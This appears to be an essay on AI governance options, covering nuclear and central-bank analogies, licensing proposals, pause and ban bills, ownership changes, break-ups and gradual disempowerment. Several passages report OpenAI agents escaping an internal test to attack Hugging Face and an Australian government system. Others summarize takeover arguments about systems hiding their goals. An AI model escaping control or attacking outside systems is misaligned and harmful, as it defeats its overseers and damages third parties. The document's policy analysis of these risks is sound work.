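The most important gap in the United States is the lack of a penalty held in reserve. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" behind INPO. AI companies do face something like this, since the Trump administration has restricted Anthropic's models and blacklisted the company, but it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing a military contract. American law has almost no steps between state fines of a few million dollars at most and the president's personal displeasure.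 Europe has a fuller range of penalties, including much larger fines and the power to withdraw models, but has had it for only a few months.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up, is the likeliest candidate to do for AI what INPO does for nuclear power. The oil industry's experience suggests how it might go wrong. The oil spill commission urged oil companies to create a safety institute separate from their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, because the association lobbied against safety rules. In 2011 the industry created its Center for Offshore Safety inside the association anyway. INPO, by contrast, stays out of public and legislative campaigns for nuclear power, according to the NRC report. An AI standards body would be more credible if it promised to do the same.

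### Do central banks show that large institutions can behave?

A more hopeful reply to the structural view is that some very powerful institutions already do roughly what the public asks. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. The Fed can create money and move markets worldwide, yet it mostly pursues those goals, does so legally, and doesn't try to take over anything else. If the Fed can follow a public mandate, perhaps an AI company can too.

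New Zealand is a fair test of whether modest reform can work, because it changed its central bank's mandate while leaving the institution in place. A 1989 law made stable prices the bank's main goal and allowed the government to dismiss the governor for missing an agreed target, initially inflation of 0% to 2%. Inflation had often been above 10% in the 1980s, and the bank reached the target by the end of 1991. The law was not the only cause, since inflation had already begun to fall. But the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without slower growth.

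Central banks do make costly mistakes. In the early 1970s, President Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman to keep interest rates low before an election, and high inflation followed. In June 2022, American inflation reached 9.1%, far above the Fed's 2% target. The Fed raised interest rates sharply, and inflation came down. Still, people outside the Fed could see these mistakes in the monthly inflation figures, and the Fed could correct them.

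So the argument refutes the broad claim that powerful organizations inevitably escape control. It supports modest reform at AI companies less strongly, because a central bank differs from them in almost every way that matters. The Fed can be careful without being overtaken by a competitor, and it gives its surplus to the Treasury. Elected politicians choose its leaders. Government statisticians measure its results, but no monthly figure shows whether Anthropic is developing AI for humanity's long-term good. Because a central bank is a public institution, its good behavior supports public control more than it supports leaving decisions with a private company.

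Wall Street's investment banks are a closer match for AI companies because they had shareholders, rivals, and bonuses that depended on each year's profit. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary program that let the largest banks assess their own risks. They badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them. The regulator's chairman ended the program in 2008 and, as the oil spill commission recounts, called it "fundamentally flawed".

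## What would stronger measures do, and at what cost?

A licensing law would give American officials the kind of power over AI developers that the nuclear regulator has over power plants. Other strong measures would ban the most capable models, change who owns the developers, or limit their size.

| Measure | The failure of modest reform that it addresses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and enforced pacing | A fine big enough to stop a race may be more than a company can pay | The regulator serves the largest companies, or the president |
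| Pause or ban | Fines and lawsuits come too late for a disaster that nobody survives | Other countries carry on |
| New owners | Investors and lenders reward speed | The same race under a new owner, with more power in fewer hands |
| Break-up | Very large companies can weaken the laws that bind them | More competitors in the race |

### A licence to train and release

The most detailed licensing proposal comes from a developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that AI now resembles cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies make them badly. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.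 The testers could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

In November he added more and organized the plan around five principles.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
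| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed testers examine the model, and the government can refuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model helps to build later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

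The first and third of these are modest reforms. The second is a licence, which in the November version also covers training and internal use. That extension matters because a licence for commercial releases would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's reason for wanting a law: "all it takes is the defection of one company". A licence also avoids the problem of a fine too large for anyone to pay, because a regulator who can stop a release beforehand doesn't need to collect a fine.

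The waiting period, the most original part of the plan, would probably delay AI progress less than one might expect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports median estimates, with wide uncertainty, from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. The delays are short partly because researchers can keep using the previous AI model while they wait for permission to use the new one.

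In the model, Anthropic's six-week training delay slows AI by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. So the company's most expensive restraint may have done less to slow AI than a rule about which model its researchers use. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and one advantage of a cap is that a regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge how dangerous a model is.

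### Who would capture the regulator?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. He argues that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $50m a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a startup with $100m in annual sales.

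A threshold based on computing power would solve most of this problem, because the startup would never reach it. But it would also exempt smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially the ones that anyone can download and alter. A law can spare small developers or cover the dangers of small models, but it can't fully do both. Since the licence is mainly for the most capable systems, sparing small developers seems the better choice.

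Some supporters of regulation, like the industry's friends, are suspicious of the companies' motives. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic's June call for the option of a pause came days after it confidentially filed for its share sale. But a company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs, so the rule can't be judged by the company's motive.

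A more serious kind of capture was behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The FAA, which Amodei chose as his model, had every power he wants for an AI regulator but depended on Boeing's employees to know when to use those powers. An AI agency would start with less expertise than the FAA and face companies that pay far better.

Politicians could also misuse the power to license models. An administration that blacklisted Anthropic over a military contract could refuse its next model out of spite or approve a friend's. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and require a defined process. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but still thinks the government should have the power, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Giving the government this power seems right for models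 near the frontier, if companies can appeal to a court and the agency publishes its reasons.

### A pause or a ban

A licence assumes that somebody can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and nobody can read the goals from the numbers.
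2. Good behavior in training is compatible with many goals. Evolution "trained" people to seek energy-rich food, and they invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. A system far more capable than people would pursue whatever goals it had, would want resources that people need, and would win any conflict over them.
4. Researchers can practice only on systems too weak to do this. The first real test comes with a system that can kill everyone, so there is no second attempt.

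They conclude that governments should ban the development of superintelligence by treaty and monitor AI chips. They suggest making it illegal to keep even nine of the best chips of 2024 together without international monitoring.

The argument depends most on the fourth step. Engineers usually learn from failures, and OpenAI's escaped agents gave researchers one to study. Careful developers can make progress without a ban if lessons from such systems apply to stronger ones. But if stronger systems fail in new ways or hide their failures, years of apparent success would be weak evidence of safety. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland expects that making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, and that a year or two would fall well short.

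Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the main American bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. It would pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules. Companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

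Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One was a safety researcher at OpenAI, and another was a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. VandeHei and Allen add that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models. These people know the technology well and could lose money on their shares, so their support is informative, though it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

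The bill's drafting is a weakness. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research. The bill bans even possessing such a system, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI, which he thinks might attract some Republicans.

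Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wants an AI agency and is open to a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he objects to a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which companies could build more powerful general systems once they had shown "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could control them. This would turn the ban into a very demanding licence. The company would have to prove that its model is safe, so a model that nobody knows how to test properly would be blocked. Under Amodei's plan, it seems that the government must find an unacceptable risk before blocking anything, so the same model could go ahead.

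A one-year pause would lead to 15 million deaths that powerful AI could have prevented, if we generously assume that AI would prevent a quarter of the roughly 60 million deaths each year as soon as it arrived. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who shares Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity should expect a pause to achieve that easily, unless the year would be wasted.

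The same arithmetic shows why China dominates the debate. If an American pause let a less careful developer build powerful AI first, and this raised the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 points, the pause would do harm even if it had no other drawbacks. Lifland would pause now, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks that stopping is infeasible, and would instead gain time by denying China chips, remote access to data centers and stolen model weights. Lifland and Amodei would both use the American lead to make time for safety work, but they disagree about whether that lead is long enough without a treaty.

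### Changing the owner

Turning a developer into a nonprofit would remove the shareholders who profit from speed. There is some evidence that ownership affects quality where customers can't easily judge it. In 2009, Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of nursing homes. Nonprofit homes gave significantly better care in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three, while the rest were mixed.

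Nursing homes, however, don't have to outspend their competitors by billions of dollars, and the need for that kind of money is why OpenAI didn't remain purely a charity. Converting Anthropic to a charity now would leave its roughly $800bn of computing commitments in place, so it would still need to sell its products. Conversion wouldn't necessarily end the race either, since the 2013 race model doesn't depend on profit.

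Nationalization would replace the investors with a government that could fund the companies without selling anything. It would be expensive, because the American constitution requires fair compensation. At the flotation price, Anthropic alone is worth about $1.4tn, more than a quarter of what the federal government collects in a year. The government would also have to persuade staff to stay, since they could resign, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. And taking over one or two companies wouldn't end the race unless the government also stopped the others.

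An international project would go further by pooling the researchers and chips of several countries, so that nobody was left to race against. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent than CERN, the European physics laboratory that supporters often mention, because CERN's members have never had much to fear from one another's discoveries. Under the plan, the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control. It failed largely because neither side would move first. The United States wanted inspections to begin before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, but that is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to share a laboratory.

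The ownership changes that companies have offered are much milder. VandeHei and Allen describe three in an October column:

- Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. With earlier pledges by founders and employees, about 20% of its shares are now meant for the public good.
- Elon Musk promised every American child one share of SpaceX, worth $10.5bn in total.
- Sam Altman has floated giving the federal government 5% of OpenAI through a fund that could pay dividends to Americans.

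These plans share the financial gains without changing who decides what to train. The payments would also be small. If OpenAI were worth $1tn, 5% of it would come to about $150 for each American. A fund that paid out a twentieth of that every year would give each person about $7, which wouldn't replace anyone's wages.

Giving shares to the state could make regulation harder. An official deciding whether to block a release would know that blocking it might reduce the value of the public's fund. With a 5% stake, this conflict of interest would be slight, because a 10% fall in the value of a $1tn company would cost the government only $5bn. The conflict would grow with the stake, and at 100% the government would be regulating a company it fully owned.

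### Breaking up the largest firms

Supporters of a break-up, such as the AI Now Institute, worry more about companies rich enough to shape the law than about any one model. Smaller companies would have less money for lobbying, and a government would find it easier to punish a company it could manage without. The cuts to California's and New York's AI laws suggest that companies already have this kind of influence.

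The race model gives the best reason for caution. In the earlier case of five hostile teams with μ = 2 and no knowledge of anyone's abilities, splitting one team in two raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 67%, while merging the five into two reduces it to zero. Taken literally, the result implies the opposite of antitrust policy, but the model leaves out everything else two such powerful companies might do.

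But separating a cloud business from an AI laboratory, or making Google and Amazon sell their stakes in Anthropic, would not add a frontier developer. It would weaken the suppliers that can press a developer to hurry, although the developer might then have to raise the same money from a less patient investor. Capping every developer's computing power would also limit size, and would slow the race.

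The practical problem with breaking up AI companies is how long it would take. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024, and a year later refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI had brought new competition. A case against an AI developer that took as long would end in about 2031. Break-up is therefore a poor response to a danger that Amodei expects within months, though it might still affect who holds power afterwards.

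### Is the state any better aligned?

Every strong measure gives power to a government, so its value depends on whether the government would use that power better than the companies would. A democratic state has two advantages over a company. Voters can remove its leaders, and it can set rules that bind every company at once.

The US government's record with dangerous technology is mixed. In 1946, it put nuclear energy under a public body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which is roughly what nationalizers want for AI. In December 1949, officials at the government's Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released radioactive iodine to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People who lived downwind didn't find out until 1986. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and in 1974 Congress split it up because the two jobs conflicted. The resulting regulator later backed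 the industry's successful inspections.

Governments also police themselves badly. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) found that publicly owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to punish them. A state-owned AI laboratory might therefore face weaker oversight than Anthropic does.

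Some uses of AI tempt states more than companies, such as the domestic surveillance at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warns that a drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse, and that AI could work out intimate details of every citizen's life from already available information. He has an interest in keeping AI in private hands, but the danger exists whatever his motives. A government that owned the best models could use them against its opponents before a court or legislature knew.

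State control might also make the international race worse. China could treat an American government project as a weapons program, even if its purpose was safety. In the race model, with two teams and a capability range of 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50% when enmity rises from 0.5 to 1.

Any treaty is hard to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips that only a few factories can make. That advantage will shrink if better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips.

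All this favors giving the state the power to stop a model rather than ownership of it. A licensing agency can abuse its power by refusing too many licenses or too few, but it can't use a system it doesn't own against the public. A company that still owns its model also has a reason to take the government to court, as Anthropic has done.

### Losing the levers slowly

The argument so far has assumed that people will still be able to influence companies and governments. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues question this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions can gradually serve people less, without any AI rebelling or any company breaking a rule. Each step looks sensible, because a firm that uses AI managers outcompetes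 one that doesn't, and a ministry that relies on AI advice works faster.

The table applies their argument to the levers behind reform.

| Lever | Why it works now | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who threaten to resign | Companies need researchers | AI does the research |
| Taxpayers and voters | Governments live mostly on taxes on people's incomes | Most revenue comes from a few AI companies |
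| Soldiers and police who refuse orders | Governments can't use force without them | Machines take their place |
| Officials who check companies' claims | They can understand the evidence | They need the companies' models to interpret it |

One objection is that people can keep political power after they lose economic importance. Pensioners don't work, but politicians still fear losing their votes. A defender of the theory can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that no society has yet had to support a whole population whose work it didn't need.

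Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of what happens when governments can live on revenue other than taxes on workers. Many have become or remained autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is one. If AI is similar, even modest institutions built now may be worth more than stronger ones built after people have lost their leverage. This argument therefore doesn't favor strong measures in general. Public ownership, for example, might make the problem worse by giving the state an income that doesn't depend on its citizens.

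### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues expect this change to be slower, because AI's effect on society depends on how fast people and organizations adapt. In medicine, AI may find drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They want to reform such institutions rather than treat them as fixed or assume that superintelligence will sweep them aside. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, without denying that it could transform society.

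Their position also casts doubt on licences and bans. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that work no matter who built the attacking model. In the two OpenAI breaches, for example, Hugging Face noticed its intruders but the Australian government didn't. Better monitoring would have helped Australia against a model built by any company or by a criminal.

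There are two reasons to doubt that resilience is enough. First, organizations under pressure may adopt AI before they are ready for it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. Second, a society can recover from a hacked portal but not from extinction, so the approach depends on the worst dangers being unlikely or slow to arrive.

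The evidence on speed is mixed. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But Reason reports that METR, a testing organization, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. The two findings are compatible because METR measured well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. Neither finding shows how much of AI research consists of such tasks.

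Resilience also raises a question of fairness, since hospitals and water companies would pay to protect themselves from risks that developers created. A tax on frontier developers could help pay for those defenses without anyone having to prove which model caused which harm.

### Do modest reforms prepare the way for strong ones?

American drug law is an encouraging precedent, up to a point. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was largely a labeling law. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. No law had required its maker to test it, and officials could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, which was something like requiring a licence. The weak 1906 law had created the inspectors who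 tracked down the remaining bottles, but the stronger law came 32 years later, and only after these deaths.

Modest reform can also reduce support for stronger measures. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this with climate policy in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). In six experiments, including one with people who worked in policymaking, participants became less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the painless measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that a weak reform reduces support for stronger ones most when its supporters exaggerate what it will achieve.

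Modest AI measures have sometimes led to stricter ones and may sometimes have delayed them. Anthropic backed disclosure laws in 2025 because the evidence they produced could help to design stricter ones, and by June 2026 Amodei was calling for a power to block models. Illinois built its audit requirement on California's weaker law. But a federal bill stalled on the day of the White House Accord, which may have relieved the pressure to legislate. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks between Amodei's first call for a slowdown and their December column, with no new laws. President Trump opposed regulation anyway, so the bill might have stalled without the Accord.

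Displacement is easiest to prove when Congress writes it into the law. Federal preemption stops states from making their own rules on a subject, so a weak federal statute can override stronger state ones. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the statute. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he would accept preemption on narrower matters such as deepfakes. An expert quoted by Stanton expects Trump to veto any AI regulation the new Democratic Congress passes. A compromise that Trump would sign might well combine federal disclosure rules with broad preemption. Such a law could override Illinois's annual audit requirement before the first audit takes place in 2028.
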